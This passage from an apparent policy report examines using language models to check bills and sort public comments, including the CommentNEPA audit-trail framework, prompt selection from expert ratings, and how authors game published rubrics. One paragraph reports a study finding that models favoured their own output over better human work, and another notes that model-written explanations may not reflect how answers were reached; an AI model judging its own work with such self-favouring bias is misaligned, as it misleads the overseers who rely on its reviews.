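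Comparing only the totals can hide new errors. Suppose the old version judged 180 of 200 test clauses correctly and the new one judges 184 correctly. The new version may have corrected 16 old errors and made 12 new ones. If all 12 concern tax credits, the office should not use the new version on tax bills.

There is good reason to check a draft with a different model from the one that wrote it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This fits an earlier result, in which OpenAI's code reviewer found fewer known faults in code by the same underlying model than in code by people. Neither test used bills. Epoch AI's finding also concerns judgments of overall quality, so a model might favour its own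 report and still notice that two figures in it conflict.

Using a second model to check a bill doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share a misreading. A legislature could test whether it helps to have a different model check each draft. It would have models A and B each draft 50 bills, plant the same kinds of fault in all of them, and have each model check both sets. If A finds 60% of the faults in its own drafts and 75% in B's, while B finds 60% in its own and 75% in A's, each model should check the other's drafts. If B finds more faults than A in both sets, the legislature should use B for every check. A rule that a different model must check each bill would require sponsors to state which model they used to draft it.

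### An audit trail for public comments

Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, built logging and correction into the software itself. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and tested their framework on letters from the public. US agencies invite comments on projects such as power plants under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and specialists sort the comments by topic and answer them. The letters respond to proposals rather than make them, but the problem is similar because an agency that reads only a model's summary may never see an objection the model left out.

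The framework limits the language model to subroutines, which are small tasks with a fixed form of input and output. Ordinary code decides which task runs next. The application, CommentNEPA, has four steps:

1. It summarises each letter.
2. It lists the letter's concerns, each with supporting quotations, and uses approximate text matching to confirm that the quotations appear in the letter.
3. It assigns each concern to one or more categories, such as "cultural resources", following written guidance from the specialists.
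4. It summarises each category, with citations to the letters.

A database records every prompt, input, output and piece of feedback, and which output fed into which later step. A specialist who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back through the category and the listed concern to the quotation and the letter it came from. The database also keeps any explanations the model wrote along the way. These can help a reader, but they are further model output and may not describe how the model reached its answer. The records also don't prove that a specialist opened the letter.

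Expert ratings change which prompts the system uses later. For each task, a language model writes several candidate prompts. A specialist's rating of an output becomes a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad, and the system tracks the average loss L_i of each prompt. It then chooses prompt i with probability

P(i) = exp(−βL_i) / Σ_j exp(−βL_j),

where β controls how strongly it favours prompts that have done well. The sum includes an option to try a new prompt, whose loss the system assumes to be the average of the others. Suppose two prompts have average losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and β is 5. The system uses the better prompt 67% of the time and the worse one 9%, and tries a new one the remaining 24%.

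Specialists have no time to rate thousands of outputs, so a second subroutine, the critic, rates them too. Whenever a specialist and the critic have rated the same output, the critic's own loss is

(specialist's loss − critic's loss)².

If the specialist's rating gives a loss of 0.7 and the critic's gives 0.2, the critic's prompt gets a loss of 0.25, and the system becomes less likely to use that prompt again. A few human ratings can thus influence many automatic ones. If the human ratings are careless or one-sided, the critic will repeat those faults in the automatic ratings.

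Specialists can review one batch of perhaps 100 letters before the system starts the next. Because the prompts can change between batches, the first and last letters may go through different prompts. The log shows this, but an agency that wants to treat all letters alike would have to rerun the early ones. The constant changes also make retesting harder, because there is no single new version to test. An agency could freeze the prompts after the first few batches, test them, and then process all the letters with them.

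Raab and colleagues compared CommentNEPA with specialists' past work on four reviews. In the table, recall for quotations is the share of the specialists' selected sentences that the system also quoted, and precision is the share of the system's quoted sentences that the specialists had selected.

| Review | Letters | Quotation recall | Quotation precision | Category recall | Category precision |
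|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel factory licence | 49 | 47.0% | 90.7% | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| Nuclear power plant licence | 82 | 30.1% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 48.9% | 49.8% |
| Solar energy plan | 1,198 | 23.5% | 72.7% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| All | 1,616 | 23.1% | 73.7% | 49.9% | 38.1% |

Recall for quotations is low partly because specialists often select long passages to preserve the context, while the system picks the sentences that best support a concern. The category results are more worrying, since the system reproduced only half of the specialists' assignments. Some of its extra assignments may be defensible, because it can put one concern in several categories, while the specialists put each concern in only one.

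All four comparisons ran without expert feedback, so they tested only the starting point, not the correction loop. The evidence for the loop comes from a toy task in which the model counted words containing "rare letters" without knowing which letters the researchers meant. Its average loss fell over 100 trials. This shows that selecting prompts can work when every answer has a clear score, but specialists' ratings of a summary will be fewer and less consistent. An agency that adopted the framework now would get a good audit trail but would still need people to read a random sample of letters in full.

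### Writing for a known rubric

People who know how an evaluator judges proposals will write their proposals to satisfy it. This is welcome when passing a check requires correcting a fault in the proposal. If sponsors know that software compares grants with appropriations, they will probably compare the amounts themselves before they submit the bill.

Other checks are easier to pass through wording alone. A clause stating that "the competent authority shall enforce this Act" passes a simple check for an enforcement body, even if no such authority exists. The Harvard instrument scores each variable using the closest chunk of text, so a long paragraph about whistleblowers could raise a bill's score even if it gave them no protection. Sponsors could also pass the arithmetic check by deleting the number of grants, because there would be nothing left to multiply. An office can prevent this by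 also checking that the number is present.

Publishing the criterion for a check can make a pass less informative. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones pass. A proposal that passes is then sound with a probability of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.30) = 75%. After the office publishes the criterion, authors adjust their wording, and 98% of sound and 80% of unsound proposals pass. The probability falls to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.80) = 55%, barely above the 50% for unchecked proposals. This calculation assumes that authors change only the wording. If they also fix the flaws in their proposals, more proposals are sound, and the check has been useful even if every proposal passes.

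If an office keeps its criteria secret, applicants can't answer a finding because they don't know the standard behind it. Experienced consultants would work out the criteria anyway, which would put first-time applicants at a disadvantage. The office can publish the criteria, the weights and some worked examples so that applicants know what it expects, while keeping secret the test clauses and which proposals a person will read in full.

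Authors may also obtain the evaluator itself, or the commercial model it runs on, and revise a draft until it reports no findings. Some revisions will fix real problems, and others will exploit what the model tends to miss. A clean report on such a draft is weaker evidence than the evaluator's test results suggest, because the tests used drafts that nobody had tuned against it. The office could check a random share of clean proposals with a second model that authors cannot access, and have lawyers read the ones on which the two models disagree.
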